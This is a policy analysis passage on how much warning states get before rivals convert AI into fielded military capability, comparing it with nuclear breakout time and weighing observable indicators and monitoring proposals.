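The number was usable because uranium and centrifuges can be counted, inspectors had the access to count them, and experts agreed on which step was slow. It was also cautious because it left out the time needed to turn the material into a weapon, as Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* notes. Defense One adds that a dash using only secret sites would take much longer. JINSA thinks that with less than two months, the United States and its partners might not be able to detect a dash and respond to it.

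After the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, Iran added centrifuges and built up its stock of enriched uranium. Breakout time fell to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association (2021), and to a week or less by November 2024, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran had done most of the slow enrichment work in advance, while inspectors published the growing totals. Other governments therefore had years of notice before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That was enough warning, but they found no response short of force that worked. Inspectors have since lost track of much of the enriched uranium, so outsiders can no longer estimate breakout time with confidence.

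### When a conversion gap works as a buffer

For AI, the conversion gap protects a rival under similar conditions. The rival must be able to see at least one of the steps, and enough time must remain after that step for it to notice, make a decision and put a response in place. The state doing the converting must also be unable to complete the slow steps in advance. The second condition is an inequality:

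time left after the first visible step > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond

The other two conditions affect the left-hand side. If outsiders can see nothing until the system is in use, the time left is zero, and work done in advance no longer adds to it. A response here means a working measure, such as a countermeasure that troops have received. Protests and emergency meetings do not count.

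Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs 14 months to respond to a rival's AI programme: 3 to detect it and confirm what it is, 2 to decide what to do and 9 to field a countermeasure. It faces two possible rivals. The newcomer has no AI targeting platform and needs 30 months to field one. Outsiders notice nothing during the first 6 months of planning, but for the next 24 they can see the newcomer building data centres, training staff and holding exercises. The veteran has had a platform for years and only needs to swap in a better model, which takes 3 months. Outsiders get their first hint after 2 months, when only 1 month remains.

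| Rival | Months left after first visible step | Months needed to respond | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 24 | 14 | 10 to spare |
| Newcomer that did half of the visible work earlier, as a civilian project | 12 | 14 | 2 short |
| Veteran | 1 | 14 | 13 short |
| Veteran, facing a country that detects and decides at once | 1 | 9 | 8 short |

Even perfect spying would not protect the country from the veteran, because just fielding a countermeasure takes nine times as long as the warning lasts. The country could cope only if it had the countermeasure ready beforehand, which is the kind of preparation Frelinger and Mueller recommend for the United States.

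Other states' warning came years earlier, while the platform was being built. Project Maven left many public traces in its first years, including protests at Google, exercises and budget documents. Rivals that acted on those signs had plenty of time to respond, but they will usually be too late if they wait for news of each new model.

Failing the inequality is not always dangerous. If the new model only saves the veteran's staff some reading, the country loses little by hearing of it late. The lack of warning matters when one upgrade would change who wins. There is no public evidence that replacing one frontier model with another in Maven did that.

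### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Whether outsiders recognise a step depends partly on how closely it resembles ordinary business. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe base their view that AI defeats traditional arms control on a broader theory. Their 2023 paper, *Dual Use Deception*, compares 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed character over time, along two dimensions.

Whether the gap gives other states usable warning depends partly on how easily they can distinguish military from civilian uses. This depends on what the technology looks like, whether the two uses require different development work, how each is deployed, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. Slower conversion gives other states more time to watch.

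The other dimension is how widely the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this "integration", which is different from the conversion step of the same name. When integration is high, inspectors see more than they were sent to check. A visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but a visit to a drone factory may show how many drones the country could make in a war and how they work.

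| | Few uses | Widely embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from about 1970: treaties that states could check by satellite | Warships between the world wars: treaty limits without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space systems since 1970: almost no agreements |

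Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses states could tell apart only through close inspection, which would reveal too much sensitive information. They place five technologies in this zone and found one arms control agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The ease of distinguishing a military technology from its civilian counterpart can change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, and the two sides agreed to limits without inspections.

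Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone, because the signs of military use are hidden in code and the technology is spreading through both the civilian and military sectors. This is a prediction, since AI was not among their 24 cases. They also classified the cases themselves, although they published their criteria. Their theory is about treaties, which require more cooperation than warning does. A state can spot a rival's new factory with a spy or a satellite, without the rival's permission. The fear of giving away secrets therefore matters only for warning systems that depend on a rival's cooperation, but the difficulty of telling military from civilian uses weakens warning as much as it weakens arms control.

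Hickey (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, applies the scheme to general-purpose models in *The GPT Dilemma* at four points: the inputs to training, the model's abilities, the systems built on it and their deployment. Computing power is the most promising input to watch, though the same chips can be used to simulate the climate or a military campaign. Hickey repeats the point that slower conversion makes military use easier to recognise. A short conversion gap therefore leaves a rival with both less time and fewer signs to notice.

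### What an outsider could see at each step

The ratings in the next table are judgements, based on the American and Ukrainian cases in earlier sections. A closed state would reveal less.

| Conversion step | Possible signs | Value as warning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Contracts, press releases, new data centres; nothing if a state downloads open weights | Fair in open countries, otherwise poor |
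| Adaptation | Job advertisements for people who label data | Almost none |
| Integration | Budget lines, suppliers' announcements | Fair for a new platform, poor for an upgrade |
| Testing | Live trials on ranges; simulations leave no trace | Fair for machines, poor for software |
| Doctrine and training | Exercises, manuals, new units, recruitment of operators | Good |
| Production | Factories, orders for motors, batteries and explosives | Good |

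The steps other states can see are mostly those that need soldiers and factories, which are also the steps AI is worst at speeding up. If coding agents cut adaptation and integration from months to days, they would shorten work that outsiders could hardly see anyway. A country watching for drone factories and pilot schools would lose little of its warning, at least until simulation replaced much of the training, but it could lose almost all warning of software that needs neither.

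Drone production is the step other states could see most easily. A programme as large as Ukraine's would be hard to hide. China would probably see an American build-up unusually well, because its companies would receive orders for parts. A Chinese build-up would be harder to see, because China already makes most of the world's commercial drones and might need few new factories. Foreign analysts would have to look for explosives, launchers, storage sites and trained crews instead.

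An accurate count of drones reveals little about the AI inside them. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) observes that a smart weapon can look exactly like a dumb one of the same type, and that a state could change the software after inspectors left, far faster than it could build more missiles. An analyst who counts 500,000 drones knows roughly how many strikes to expect, but not whether the drones will still find their targets under jamming, because that depends on software that engineers may have replaced overnight.

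Large exercises reveal more about quality. An outside researcher watched one of the exercises behind Maven and published an account of it. A rival can see which units take part, how often they practise and whether several services connect their systems. A long absence of exercises is also informative, because an army that has never practised with swarms at scale is unlikely to use them well the first time. But exercises can also disguise preparations for an attack. Russia described the troops it gathered near Ukraine before February 2022 as taking part in exercises, and governments that looked at the same satellite pictures disagreed about what would follow.

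Changing the model inside a working system leaves far fewer traces. The Pentagon's removal of Claude involved a lawsuit and leaked memos, yet accounts still conflicted about how far it had gone. Foreign intelligence services may know more than journalists, but they would probably need someone inside the classified network to find out. If a closed state made the same change voluntarily, there would be no lawsuit or press office to reveal it.

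Cyber preparations are even harder to see. Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers were using its product, and by then the intrusions had begun. Hackers using open-weight models would avoid even that detection. Faster models may also let attackers wait for a crisis before breaking in, so defenders would no longer have early intrusions as a warning sign.

### How far a state could rely on the buffer

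The best argument for relying on the buffer is that the most damaging capabilities would need a lot of hardware. Finding every missile submarine, stopping a nuclear counterattack and leading an invasion with swarms would all take large numbers of sensors, interceptors or drones. A rival that can see this hardware does not need to see the software. Building the hardware takes years in peacetime, which is longer than most plausible response times. The main exception is a cyberattack on command systems, though the forces needed to exploit it might still be visible.

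Advance preparation weakens this argument, but less for hardware than for networks, data and staff. An armed force that gets its networks approved, its databases connected and its staff trained for office work and logistics has most of what it needs for targeting. None of this breaks a rule or looks alarming, and once a state has finished these steps, its rivals can no longer count on the time they take. Preparing hardware early means building it early, which rivals can see. States watching Iran install centrifuges could tell that their margin was shrinking before any final dash for a bomb, and the same would be true of stockpiled drones or interceptors.

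The Pentagon's target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release seems to cut directly into the warning time that the gap gives other states. Rivals can still see the release date and assume that American users will have the model within a month, which is safer than assuming the older lags of five months or more. But the release date may mislead them. *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo on frontier AI and national security by Rosen and Covino, notes that companies typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. A government could in principle have such a model before the public knew it existed. The 30-day target undermines warning of an upgrade to headquarters software much more than warning of a new drone force, because it covers only the delivery of the model.

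War speeds up the conversion of AI into fielded military capability, so other states could have less warning than the usual figures suggest. The conversion times that analysts quote for American programmes are mostly peacetime records and include a lot of waiting. Nuclear breakout time is a better model because it assumes that a state uses all its available machines and material at once. A rival that treated the Fire Scout helicopter's six years from first flight to clearance as its buffer would overestimate its warning time. The American LUCAS drone and Ukraine's wartime approvals are better guides.

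Urgency can also shorten the defender's response. Suppose that war cuts the newcomer's 24 visible months to 8 and the other country's 14-month response to 5. The other country still has 3 months to spare if it responds immediately, but it may not know when the newcomer began to rush. If it takes four months to notice, only 4 of the 8 months remain, and it needs 5. Warning that is long enough on a peacetime schedule can therefore be too short against a state that secretly works at wartime speed.

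False alarms do the most harm where military and civilian signs look alike. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the 1963 test-ban negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the two countries needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

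The problem is worse for AI because sudden military use would be rare and its warning signs also have civilian causes. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a rival is preparing such a use. A sign such as a surge of activity in its data centres appears in 90% of the years when the rival is preparing. It also appears in 30% of the years when the rival is not, because companies train and run models for their own reasons. A state that saw the surge should then put the chance that the rival is preparing at only about 14%.

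chance that the alarm is real = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

Six out of seven alarms would be false, even though the sign appears in nearly every real case. If ordinary business almost never produced the sign, so that it appeared in only 2% of innocent years, about 70% of alarms would be real. An unlicensed uranium mine would have been such a sign under the 1946 plan. For AI, the nearest equivalents are probably stocks of explosive drones and repeated exercises with them.

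How reliable a warning sign must be depends on what a government intends to do when it appears. A false alarm that leads a government to spend more on network defence wastes some money at worst. A false alarm that leads it to sabotage a data centre, as the deterrence theory of Hendrycks and colleagues allows, could start the conflict the warning was meant to prevent.

### Proposals for earlier warning

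Rosen and Covino make the most direct proposal for AI. They want the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies to give top priority to tracking rivals' computing infrastructure, models, research talent and military thinking about AI. That office, the National Cyber Director and the government's AI testing centre (CAISI) would together list measurable indicators that a dangerous capability is approaching. Each indicator would be tied to a response agreed in advance, such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated defence.

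Agreeing on responses early would shorten the decision time, which is 2 of the 14 months in the invented example. The memo's two examples are also fairly safe if triggered by mistake. However, the memo does not specify the indicators or thresholds, and it mostly proposes to track the supply of models, where civilian and military activity are hardest to separate. A list of indicators aimed at the conversion gap would also need to cover exercises, operator training, purchases of motors and explosives, and the number of ordinary units that use a system every day.

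Rosen and Covino estimate that China is seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which suggests that testing American models can give warning without espionage. When American or British testers find that a new model can break into a hardened network, they learn what others will probably be able to do within the year. That lead is usually long enough for defenders to install updates. It would be longer if testers saw models earlier, and Rosen and Covino ask CAISI to negotiate access to those that companies use only internally. This warning is available only to the leading country, or to an ally that its companies give access. The tests also don't show what a rival's armed forces have done with its model, only what the model may be capable of.

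Daley examines a cooperative version, in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above an agreed amount of computing and let a joint body check records from the chips. It would aim to reduce surprise without imposing any limits. It suits AI better than most inspection schemes do because a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power, and produces evidence before the model is finished.

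Monitoring would give warning only if the checks ran during training. If the monitors discover an undeclared run only after the state has trained the model and copied it, Daley writes, the regime "provides information, not a warning". The amount of computing used in training is also an unstable measure of a model's abilities, because better algorithms get more from the same chips and a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. From a declared run, other states would learn only that a better model is coming, which in either country is usually a commercial event.

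The monitoring would reveal secrets. A rival could learn from records of chip use how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and how often a company runs experiments, and better AI will later extract more from the same records. A government that fears this will provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain and likely to demand more. Daley proposes designing the checks to confirm compliance while releasing as little else as possible. Researchers have shown that this can reduce leaks in six narrow tasks, which is far from showing that it would work for a treaty between hostile states. The leading state would also have little reason to sign if it believed that its lead would be decisive.

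CNAS's paper suggests limiting physical features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size, range or warhead, instead of its software. States worried about autonomous swarms could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Such a ban looks less plausible now than it did in 2022, because these drones carry out most strikes in Ukraine, and the paper says that states rarely give up a weapon with high military value. Declaring stocks of drones and announcing large exercises in advance would be a much smaller concession. It would not prevent anyone from improving the software, but it would make the most visible part of the conversion gap easier to measure and an undeclared build-up harder to explain as routine.
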